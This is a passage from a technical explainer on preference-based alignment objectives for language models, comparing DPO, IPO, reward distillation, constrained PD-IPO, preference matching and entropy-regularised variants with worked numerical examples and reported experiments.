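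The reward model in two-stage RLHF uses the same logistic loss, so its ideal gap is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its gaps are then finite, so β again affects the optimal policy. If the reward model scores A three points above B and the reference policy produces them equally often, the optimal policy produces A 95% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 3 and 57% at β = 10. At DPO's limit, it produces A 100% of the time at all three values of β.

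This protection is partly accidental, because the size of the gap depends on how developers regularised the reward model and how long they trained it. Fisch and colleagues make the protection deliberate through reward distillation. They first train a reward model, then fit the policy to its score differences by minimising

E[(r(y) − r(y') − β·h_π(y, y'))²].

The method remains offline because the policy can learn from existing responses. If the training pairs cover every possible response and π_ref gives each one a nonzero probability, the method has the same optimum as RLHF with the same reward. When the scores are finite, this optimum also gives every response a nonzero probability.

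### Maximising the win rate

Azar and colleagues instead choose a Ψ with a limited range. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximises its average win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. Let w(y) be the average win rate of y. The optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/β).

Since w lies between 0 and 1, the policy can multiply the reference odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β), however one-sided the preferences are. This limit is large when β is small, so IPO can still produce an extreme policy.

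One could estimate w and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, but IPO avoids both steps. Taking logarithms of the formula for two responses and subtracting gives

h_π*(y, y') = (w(y) − w(y'))/β.

The optimal policy therefore minimises the average squared difference between the two sides. The dataset contains only individual picks, not w. Let I be 1 if the annotator picked y and 0 if they picked y'. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing w(y) − w(y') with I in the squared loss does not change which policy minimises it.

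This is not obvious, because for a particular pair the average of I is p(y ≻ y'), which generally differs from w(y) − w(y'). The two losses agree only after averaging over pairs. To see why, write a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h_π(y, y') = a(y) − a(y'). Both squares contain the same h_π² term, so only their cross terms could lead to different policies. These are proportional to

E[h_π·I] = E[a(y)·w(y)] − E[a(y')·(1 − w(y'))] = E[a(y)·(2w(y) − 1)]

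and

E[h_π·(w(y) − w(y'))] = 2E[a(y)·w(y)] − 2E[a(y)]·E[w(y)] = E[a(y)·(2w(y) − 1)].

The last step uses the fact that the average of w over μ is 1/2. The proof requires both responses in each pair to be independent draws from μ.

Each recorded comparison can enter the loss twice, once in the order winner, loser with I = 1, and once in the reverse order with I = 0. With h_π now taken from winner to loser, the average of the two terms is

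½·[(h_π − 1/β)² + h_π²] = (h_π − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

L_IPO(π) = E[(h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))²].

DPO's loss always falls as the winner's lead grows, but IPO's loss starts to rise once the lead exceeds 1/(2β). Fisch and colleagues note that IPO is a special case of reward distillation in which the reward depends only on which response won. In the notation used here, the winner's reward is 1/2 higher than the loser's.

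### Two responses

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and a share p of annotators prefer A. A's average win rate minus B's is then p − 1/2 for any μ that produces only these two responses. IPO therefore produces A with probability σ((p − 1/2)/β), while DPO uses the log-odds of p in place of p − 1/2.

| Prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
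| 60% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 73% |
| 75% | 75% | 56% | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% | over 99.99% | 99.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |

When the preference is certain, IPO's probability is σ(0.5/β). It approaches 50%, the reference value, as β grows, whereas DPO's stays at 100%.

The same β constrains the policy more strongly in IPO than in DPO. When preferences are nearly even, the log-odds are about 4(p − 1/2), so IPO changes the policy only about a quarter as much as DPO does. An experiment that uses the same β for both may therefore be comparing policies that were constrained to different degrees.

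IPO also reduces the exaggeration of trivial but consistent preferences without removing it. The gap in log-odds for the spelling mistake that 99% of annotators notice is 11 times the gap for the dangerous dose that 60% notice. With IPO, the ratio is 4.9.

### Three responses

Suppose a dataset contains one comparison of each pair among A, B and C, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C. The reference policy is uniform. Writing a, b and c for the policy's log-ratios to π_ref, IPO minimises

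(a − b − 1/(2β))² + (b − c − 1/(2β))² + (a − c − 1/(2β))².

Adding a constant to all three log-ratios doesn't change the loss, so we can require them to sum to zero. Setting the slopes to zero then gives a = 1/(3β), b = 0 and c = −1/(3β). At β = 1, IPO's probabilities are 45% for A, 32% for B and 23% for C, while DPO's optimum gives A 100% at every β. Azar and colleagues trained both methods on this dataset for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO always converged to a policy that chose A, while IPO stayed closer to uniform when β was larger.

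If C had beaten A instead, the data would form a cycle. Each response would have one win and one loss, and both methods would return the uniform reference policy. So even with one label per pair, DPO's optimum need not be extreme if the comparisons overlap and link the responses in both directions. Datasets with a single pair per prompt have no such overlap.

Fisch and colleagues found that, because IPO's target is fixed, adding a record that one response beat another can reduce the winner's lead over the loser. If the data record only that A beat B and B beat C, IPO can give each pair its target gap of 1/(2β), which puts A ahead of C by 1/β. Adding a record that A beat C reduces this lead to 2/(3β). With ten ranked responses, comparing only neighbours puts the best ahead of the worst by 4.5/β, while comparing every pair reduces the lead to 0.9/β.

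The smaller gap is correct for IPO's objective, because it equals the difference in average win rates against a uniform μ, divided by β. The larger gap arises because IPO's derivation requires the responses in a pair to be drawn independently from μ, and pairs of neighbours are not. This matters in practice because offline datasets often pair responses selectively. Fisch and colleagues found almost no such effect with a version of DPO that adds a penalty for giving low probability to the reference policy's responses.

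### Dependence on the sampled responses

IPO ranks responses by their average win rate, as an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit does, even though IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model. In an example from Azar and colleagues, four equally common responses have average win rates of 50%, 38%, 44% and 69%, so with a uniform reference policy both IPO and DPO favour the fourth. At β = 0.1, the fourth response has 78% of the probability under IPO's optimum and more than 99.9% under DPO's.

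*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how μ affects IPO's ranking. It proves that for any fixed μ, there are preferences for which IPO does not rank first a response that beats every other by majority. For any preferences with such a majority winner, some μ does put it first. But finding that μ requires knowledge of the preferences, and an offline dataset fixes μ before training starts. In some cases where the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, no μ that includes every response reproduces the full order.

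Under strong stochastic transitivity, IPO ranks responses correctly for every μ, but the sizes of the gaps between them still depend on μ. In the earlier example, the win rates are 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 90% for A over C. If μ produces A, B and C with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%, the average win rates of A and B differ by 0.19. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, they differ by 0.24. At β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the reference odds of A over B by 6.7 in the first case and 11 in the second. DPO's ideal policy is the same in both cases because a single score for each response fits these preferences exactly. IPO's response to certain preferences is bounded, but in exchange its policy depends on μ even when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

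IPO's limit on how far the policy moves also depends on keeping the reference policy fixed. Suppose a developer trains in rounds and resets π_ref to the latest policy after each one. With two responses and a certain preference, every round adds 0.5/β to the log-odds of the preferred response. At β = 1, its probability rises from 50% to 62% after one round and 99.3% after ten, without any new comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences satisfy a strict form of strong transitivity, repeated resetting eventually gives the top response all the probability.

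### Missing responses and single labels

Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's population loss has a unique minimum when μ, π_ref and the permitted policies all give positive probability to the same responses. They also show how uniqueness can fail. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, but the dataset compares only A with B. If A always wins, the loss at β = 1 is lowest when A is about 1.65 times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C, so a policy that never writes C can have the same loss as one that writes it 99% of the time.

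*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that the divergence from π_ref can then be infinite. If the reference policy never writes C, a policy that sometimes does has infinite KL divergence from it, yet can still minimise the IPO loss. That loss restricts only the relative probabilities of compared responses, although Azar and colleagues say that IPO always regularises its solution towards π_ref. With one pair per prompt, the loss restricts only the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses.

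The squared loss also cannot recover the strength of a preference from a single label. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the correct IPO gap for these two responses is 0.3/β. But a flexible policy that fits one label exactly will put A ahead by 0.5/β if that annotator chose A, and behind by 0.5/β if they chose B. IPO limits how far a mistaken or unusual label can move the policy, but the policy can still fit it. To estimate the strength of a preference, the method needs repeated labels or must generalise from similar pairs.

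### Tests on language models

The original experiments with IPO used only three or four possible responses, and Azar and colleagues left language models to future work. Later experiments show that IPO's bounded objective does not prevent all the side effects of preference training. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training with either DPO or IPO on the HH-RLHF preference dataset significantly reduced scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, even though these tasks have little to do with the preference data. A third method, with a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy, maintained its performance.

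Fisch and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and reward distillation on summarising online posts. They used one reward model both to relabel the preference data and to judge the results. They then selected 30,000 training pairs so that the longer summary was preferred in a chosen share of comparisons, from 20% to 80%. This created a misleading link between length and quality.

When longer summaries won at most half the time, all three versions of reward distillation significantly outperformed both DPO and IPO. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model beat both. Fisch and colleagues tuned each method's regularisation separately, so a shared β does not explain the results. However, because a reward model supplied the labels, a single score could represent them, which may favour methods that fit an explicit reward. These experiments support adding a reward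 model or a direct penalty, but they don't establish that IPO works better than DPO for language models.

### Adding a constraint

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends IPO to cases where helpfulness and harm conflict. Its method, PD-IPO, uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. It maximises the policy's average helpfulness win rate, minus the KL penalty, while keeping the policy's average harm rate at or below a limit κ. A response's harm rate is the chance that a judge considers it more harmful than a response from π_ref.

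A multiplier λ sets the price of harm. If w_r is the average win rate for helpfulness and w_c is the harm rate, the optimal policy for a given λ is

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((w_r(y) − λ·w_c(y))/β).

PD-IPO first trains a policy for helpfulness alone. It then trains a second policy whose log-ratio gaps differ from the first policy's by λ/β times the difference in harm rates. If the estimated harm rate exceeds κ, the algorithm raises λ and trains the second policy again.

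Suppose A is always more helpful than B, but judges consider A more harmful 80% of the time. If the reference policy π_ref writes A and B equally often, their helpfulness win rates differ by 0.5 and their harm rates by 0.3. The log-odds of writing A are then (0.5 − 0.3λ)/β. With κ = 0.5, the constraint allows the policy to write A at most half the time, and λ = 5/3 makes it write A exactly half the time for any β. This limit requires the policy to be no more harmful than π_ref on average, so it gives little protection if π_ref is harmful.

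Wei and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall and its violation of the constraint shrink as the numbers of comparisons and updates grow. They assume that every response's probability can be adjusted freely and that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. They also tested PD-IPO and a DPO-based version, PD-DPO, on language models. The table gives average scores from separate models of harmlessness and helpfulness, where higher is better.

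| Method | Llama 3 8B: harmless | Llama 3 8B: helpful | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless | Qwen2.5 7B: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

PD-IPO did better than PD-DPO on both measures with Llama, and was much more harmless with Qwen. This advantage may come from the data and not from IPO's objective, because PD-DPO used recorded preference labels, while PD-IPO estimated win rates from repeated comparisons of newly sampled responses. Repeated comparisons show how strong a preference is, which a dataset with only one label per pair cannot.

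## Whether maximising reward is the right target

Even if a single reward represented everyone's preferences perfectly, it would still be an open question whether a language model should maximise it. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody has justified RLHF's objective, and proposes that a model should learn a distribution of responses instead.

### The argument against the objective

Developers start with prompts, responses and recorded choices. None of these is a reward, so they need a reason to maximise one. Existing theory does not provide that reason. A typical theorem shows that, with enough comparisons, a method approaches the policy that is optimal under the true reward and the KL penalty. One could prove the same kind of theorem about a method that minimises the reward, so convergence alone cannot show that an objective is worth pursuing.

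The next step in the argument is to treat RLHF's objective as an ordinary statistical one, with a term fitted to data and a regulariser that relies on a starting model, π_ref. A regulariser compensates for scarce data, so its weight, β, should fall to zero as the data grow. As β approaches zero, however, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even when rewards are finite. Unanimous labels cause a similar collapse by making rewards infinite. Keeping β fixed avoids the collapse caused by shrinking it, but π_ref then continues to influence the policy however many comparisons there are.

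Suppose an ideal model would write responses A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Call this target π*. The reference policy writes them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Let the reward be γ·log π*(y) for some constant γ > 0, so that responses the target favours score higher. By the closed form, the optimal RLHF policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp(γ·log π*(y)/β) = π_ref(y)·π*(y)^(γ/β).

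The table shows this policy for γ = 1.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| 1 | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| 0.67 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Target | 60% | 30% | 10% |

No β recovers the target exactly, because matching the odds of A to B requires 1/β = 1.58 and matching the odds of B to C requires 1/β = 1.46. The best β comes close only because this π_ref is nearly proportional to a power of the target. If π_ref assigned A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the closest RLHF policy would assign them about 52%, 44% and 5%. RLHF can recover the target exactly if π_ref is uniform and β = γ, but no real language model is uniform over texts.

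*Beyond RLHF* reports a small simulation of the dilemma, with ten prompts, ten responses, and randomly generated target and reference policies. Even with the best β for each dataset size, from 32 to 65,536 comparisons, RLHF's error levelled off above zero, while the error of a corrected objective kept falling. But the simulated annotators followed the model on which the correction is based, and the corrected objective used the right γ. The simulation therefore confirms the algebra but does not show that real preferences need the correction.

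As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on a single response only if that response alone has the highest reward. When a program marks answers as right or wrong, all right answers tie, and the limit is π_ref restricted to right answers. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that the network will then collapse anyway, because at small β even a slight gain in the share of right answers outweighs any increase in divergence from π_ref. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) analyses another effect of ties. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds under π_ref at every β, so a right answer that π_ref rarely produces remains rare compared with one it often produces.

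### A target that generates the preferences

*Beyond RLHF* starts from the target instead of a reward. It assumes that people's choices reveal the target's probabilities:

p(y ≻ y') = π*(y)^γ / (π*(y)^γ + π*(y')^γ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with r = γ·log π*. In the example, with γ = 1, A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 86% of the time. With γ = 0.1, A would beat B only 52% of the time, although the target still produces A twice as often as B.

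Three training objectives follow. The first, preference likelihood, chooses the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

−E[log σ(γ·log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)))].

This is DPO's loss with π_ref removed and γ in place of β. In practice, a separate term, β·KL(π‖π_ref), keeps the policy near the reference. Estimating that term requires sampling new responses from the policy but no new judgments.

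Preference distillation first fits an ordinary reward model R̂, which predicts that y beats y' with probability q = σ(R̂(y) − R̂(y')). One could draw artificial labels with these probabilities and apply the likelihood loss to them. Averaging over the labels removes the randomness and gives

−q·log p_π − (1 − q)·log(1 − p_π), where p_π = σ(γ·log(π(y)/π(y'))).

This loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the win rates predicted by the policy and the reward model, so training moves the policy's prediction towards the reward model's. Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation instead uses squared error to match differences in score.

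The remaining objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*). This equals −E[log π*(y)] − H(π), where responses come from π and H(π) = −E[log π(y)] is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. Under the assumed model, log π* is the reward divided by γ, plus a constant. Substituting R̂ and multiplying by γ turns the problem into

maximise E[R̂(y)] + γ·H(π),

to which developers can again add a KL penalty. The result is RLHF with an entropy bonus, and its optimal policy is proportional to

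π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ))·exp(R̂(y)/(β+γ)).

If R̂ is correct, this is a weighted geometric mean of π_ref and π*, rescaled to sum to 1. The weight of π_ref is β/(β + γ), which goes to zero as β does. In the example, RLHF at β = 0.1 wrote A 99.9% of the time. The corrected objective gives 57%, 31% and 12%, and at β = 0 it gives the target exactly. The entropy bonus removes the dilemma because the policy keeps some variety even when β is zero.

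However, the comparisons cannot determine γ. Win rates of 67%, 75% and 86% imply a target of 60%, 30% and 10% if γ = 1, but 78%, 20% and 2% if γ = 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% if γ = 2. Each target, combined with its own γ, reproduces the win rates exactly. The developer therefore still decides how concentrated the policy should be, by choosing γ instead of β.

The link between preference and probability is an assumption. Most people may prefer A to B without wanting a model to write both in proportion to the votes. *Beyond RLHF* replies that its objectives closely resemble existing ones, so it only makes their hidden assumptions explicit. It also keeps the Bradley-Terry model, which excludes circular preferences, but suggests extending the approach to other models of choice.

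### What the error bounds establish

For all three objectives, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of KL(π*‖π) for the trained policy π is at most a constant times

(C_Π/γ²)·log(|Π|/δ)/n

for preference likelihood and distillation, and at most a constant times

log(|Π|/δ)/n + (C_R/γ²)·log(|R|/δ)/n

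for reverse KL. Here |Π| and |R| are the numbers of candidate policies and reward models. The coefficients C_Π and C_R measure how well the sampled responses cover those that matter under the target.

The proof for preference likelihood has three steps. Maximum likelihood estimates win rates with a squared error of order 1/n. If log-probabilities have a limited range, accurate win rates imply accurate log-probabilities. The KL divergence is then at most a constant multiple of the squared error in log-probabilities, so it is also of order 1/n.

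All three theorems set β to zero and assume the target is among the candidates. They also require every candidate's log-probabilities to stay within some distance R of their average over μ. The constant grows exponentially with R. For preference likelihood with R = 1 and γ = 1, it is about 300,000, even though no response can then be more than 7.4 times as likely as another. Probabilities of real texts vary far more, so the theorems establish a rate but don't give a usable estimate of how much data training needs.

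*Beyond RLHF* also uses the bounds to explain why RLHF tends to outperform DPO. Reverse KL uses the comparisons only to fit the reward model, so its bound multiplies C_R by log |R|, while the likelihood bound multiplies C_Π by log |Π|. If the reward models form a smaller and simpler class than the policies, reverse KL has the lower bound. But a method with a higher upper bound may still have the smaller error. Showing that the likelihood method does worse would require a lower bound on its error. The theorems also concern the new objectives, which only resemble RLHF and DPO. There are other explanations for RLHF's advantage as well.

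### Tests on summaries and chat

*Beyond RLHF* compares each objective with the most similar existing one. For distillation, this is REBEL, which fits the policy's log-ratios to reward differences by squared error. The first test used two Pythia models and TL;DR, a dataset of online posts and summaries. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human ones on 600 posts.

| Objective | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | Win rate, 6.9 billion parameters |
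|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference likelihood | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Each new objective outperformed its counterpart at both sizes, by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points. The standard deviations over three training runs were between 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Preference likelihood also ended with about half as much divergence from π_ref as DPO.

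DPO and preference likelihood scored more than 20 points below the other four methods at both sizes. They learned from recorded comparisons, while the other four learned from a reward model's scores on newly generated responses. The other four also trained for longer and used a different sampling temperature in the test, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole gap.

The second test trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate was 53.2% for preference likelihood against 44.7% for DPO, and 54.5% for distillation against 52.0% for REBEL. The corresponding gains on Arena-Hard, another automatic benchmark, were only 1.4 and 2.1 points, and the methods practically tied on MT-Bench. Preference likelihood had a KL weight of zero, so its loss did not contain π_ref. Only the starting point and the short training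 kept the policy near the reference. The result therefore does not support the claim that an explicit KL penalty makes preference likelihood safer than DPO.

These tests measure how good the responses are, not whether the policy's probabilities match a target. In the TL;DR test, DPO and preference likelihood wrote their summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling. That discards most of the distribution that preference likelihood is supposed to recover. The values of γ were also small. Preference likelihood used γ = 0.01, at which a response that wins 60% of comparisons must be about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as its rival. A small γ is practical because long texts differ enormously in probability even when they are equally good. But that difference also suggests that the probability of an exact text is a poor measure of how much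 people like it.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already proposed an entropy term, out of concern for minority opinions. They call a policy preference matching if

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')),

which is the target above with γ = 1. If 70% of people prefer A to B, such a policy writes A seven times for every three times it writes B.

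RLHF at β = 1 multiplies the preference odds by the reference odds. If 70% of people prefer A to B but π_ref produces B 99 times as often as A, the trained policy produces A in only 2.3% of the cases where it produces either one. In the extreme case, one side's preferences have practically no effect on the policy, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. This can happen even if the reward model is perfect.

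They derive the correction by asking which regulariser R(π) would make the matching policy optimal. For one prompt, the objective is Σ π_i·(r_i + R(π_i)), and the probabilities must sum to 1. At the optimum,

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i·R'(π_i)

has the same value for every response. A matching policy has r_i = log π_i plus a constant, so R(π) + π·R'(π) = −log π plus a constant. The left-hand side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

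R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only constants to the objective, leaving an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. The usual KL penalty also contains log π_ref, so it cannot produce matching unless π_ref is uniform. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family does not remove the reference's influence.

Plain preference matching produced unreadable text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is token by token, and lower values usually indicate more natural text. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity was 2,344 for preference matching and about 7 for RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suspect the cause is the number of possible texts. Almost all sequences of tokens are nonsense, but the matching formula gives each of them some probability. If sensible texts scored ten points higher than nonsense, each would be about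 22,000 times as likely as a nonsense text, but if there were a million nonsense texts for every sensible one, most outputs would still be nonsense.

Their conditional version keeps the entropy bonus only where π_ref's probability is above a cutoff, and elsewhere uses the ordinary penalty for departing from π_ref. They tested it by generating pairs of responses and measuring the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

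These policies still did not match the preferences closely. If a reward model prefers one response 80% of the time, a policy that gives both equal probability has a divergence of only 0.22. The Llama model's output entropy also fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the bonus is meant to increase variety. Its average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, which complicates the comparison because a text's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length differences may explain why π_ref's relative probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%. If so, the imbalance may have little to do with opinions, since a model can express the same opinion in a short or long text.

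### Separating variety from the reference

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. Their objective is

maximise E[r(y)] + α·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y)].

The first weight, α, sets how much the objective rewards variety, and β sets how much it rewards responses that are likely under π_ref. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/α)·exp(r/α). RLHF and two of the proposed corrections are special cases with different values of α and β.

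| Objective | Weight on entropy | Weight on log π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | β | β |
| Reverse KL in *Beyond RLHF* | β + γ | β |
| Plain preference matching | 1 | 0 |

Slocum and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in trained models to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the maximisation of average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The second diagnosis is more accurate, because without the penalty the policy would write only the highest-scoring response. However, RLHF uses a single β to weight both the entropy bonus and the pull towards π_ref. When developers choose a small β, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, partly to let the policy move away from π_ref, they also make the entropy bonus very small.

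The split can also be applied offline, using DPO's loss with α multiplying the policy's log-ratio and β multiplying the reference's. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it kept giving the doctor the same name. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but introduced strings that were not words, because ordinary temperature flattens every token choice separately. Training with α = 2β gave similar variety with much less damage. It flattens the distribution over whole texts and keeps the most preferred text the most likely.

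In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, full proportional representation (α = 1) was not the best setting. Quality fell when α was large, and they suggest that noisy labels are one reason. If 20% of annotators choose the worse response by mistake, a policy that matches the annotators' choices in proportion reproduces the mistake 20% of the time, whereas a policy that favours the majority filters it out.

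### When the best response is enough

Preference matching is clearly wrong for the two medical answers that differ only in a dangerous dose. If 60% of annotators choose the safe answer because the error is hard to spot, a matching policy gives the dangerous one 40% of the time. If π_ref produces both equally often, RLHF at β = 0.1 gives the dangerous answer less than 2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and propose matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

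The case for varied answers is stronger when people disagree about values. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which four options receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. A model that names the first option 99% of the time hides the disagreement, but so does a model that samples one option in proportion to the votes, because each user sees only one option. A single answer that sets out all four positions could serve everyone better, and reward maximisation can produce such an answer if annotators prefer it.

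Samples can also be useful in combination. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. If only the less popular technique works, a policy that always chooses the more popular one will fail however many samples it generates.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, acknowledge that only the single best output may matter in translation or summarisation. They reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the model's most likely output is often poor. Sampling several answers and combining them can do better than using that output. This is a good reason to preserve useful variety during training, but it does not require the probabilities to equal vote shares.

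### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak and colleagues offer another answer to the dilemma, which is to view RLHF as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result to get the posterior probability. The optimal RLHF policy has this form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Halving β squares the likelihoods, as if the same evidence had arrived twice independently. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence, using the same algebra as the derivation of the closed form.

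On this reading, the posterior is the intended target and the influence of π_ref is part of it, so a fixed β does not mean that the policy has failed to learn. More comparisons make the estimate of r more accurate, but they do not change how strongly an accurate reward should shift the prior. Whether the influence of π_ref is desirable depends on what information it contains that the comparisons lack. The unreadable text from plain preference matching suggests that π_ref contains a lot of such information, including which sequences of tokens are sensible. It may also contain biases that developers want to remove.

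The Bayesian reading does not explain why exp(r/β) is the right likelihood or which β to use, and Korbak and colleagues say that it offers limited guidance on such choices. It also does not justify maximising reward in itself. They point out that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty makes a model produce degenerate text, while a method that minimises a different divergence from a target distribution works about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF works because it brings the model close to a suitable target distribution, and that maximising reward is only one way to describe this process.

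The explicit penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same KL divergence, training with a penalty achieves more learned reward than stopping training early without one, but no more true reward.

### How quickly the best response emerges

If the aim is only to find the best response, far fewer comparisons may be enough. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks first, and calls this loss temperature-zero regret. It is zero whenever the top response is correct, even if the rest of the policy is inaccurate.

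It takes far fewer comparisons to identify the better of two responses than to determine how often an RLHF policy should write it. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B. After 100 independent comparisons, the chance that B has at least as many votes as A is below 4 in a million, but the estimated log-odds still have a standard error of about 0.23. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the policy's odds of writing A rather than B by a factor of ten.

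Kang proves a general version for offline comparisons between responses drawn from π_ref. The expected regret after n comparisons is at most

2·D·N·exp(−c·n),

where D is the largest possible loss of reward and N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class to a fixed accuracy. Earlier bounds for recovering the full KL-regularised policy fall only as 1/n. The faster rate depends on a margin. In every candidate reward function, the best response must lead all others by at least some fixed amount. A candidate that ranks the wrong response first then fits the true preferences worse by at least a fixed amount, and the chance that it nevertheless fits the data best falls exponentially with n.

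The exponent c can be tiny. It is about one ten-millionth if all scores lie between −1 and 1 and every reward function that scores the wrong response highest has a logistic loss at least 0.01 above the minimum. The bound is then informative only after tens of millions of comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

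The margin assumption is hard to defend for language, because the best response usually has paraphrases that are almost as good. These near-ties undermine the proof of the exponential rate, but they may have little practical effect on this measure, since choosing a paraphrase of the best response loses almost no reward. A larger obstacle is that nobody can score every possible text to find the best one. Developers can select the best of a limited number of samples or train with a small β, but both methods depend on how the reward model scores responses that are rare in the data.

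Kang ran a simulation 200 times, with six possible responses to each prompt and up to 1,000 comparisons per run. An exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the average regret, while a curve proportional to 1/n explained 65.6%. However, Kang had searched for a true reward with a clear margin, and the candidate rewards included one that scored all six responses equally. The simulation therefore shows the predicted pattern in a favourable case but does not meet the theorem's conditions.

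## What a fixed dataset can and cannot support

A set of comparisons contains little information about responses that the sampling policy μ rarely generates. Suppose μ generates a certain response with probability 0.001, and annotators compare 100 pairs of responses to the prompt. There is an 82% chance that the response never appears. If it does appear, it will probably do so only once. The reward model still scores the response, usually with either no label for it or a single one, which is weak evidence.

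Optimising such scores can cause over-optimisation, in which the true quality of a policy's responses falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether this happens because the dataset lacks the necessary information or because training methods use the data badly. No method can reliably find an excellent response that is absent from the data. It is possible to avoid favouring responses whose rewards are unknown, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual methods fail to do so.

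### Measuring coverage

Assume for now that π_ref generated the responses in the dataset, so μ = π_ref. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The coefficient equals 1 for π_ref itself, and higher values mean poorer coverage. If a policy always writes the same response, its coefficient is 2 when π_ref gives that response probability 1/2, and 1,000 when π_ref gives it probability 0.001.

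The coefficient limits how far errors in the reward model can mislead a policy. Let e(y) be the error on response y, and let ε be its root mean square over responses from π_ref. The average error over responses from π is

E_π|e(y)| = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y))·|e(y)|] ≤ ε·√C^π.

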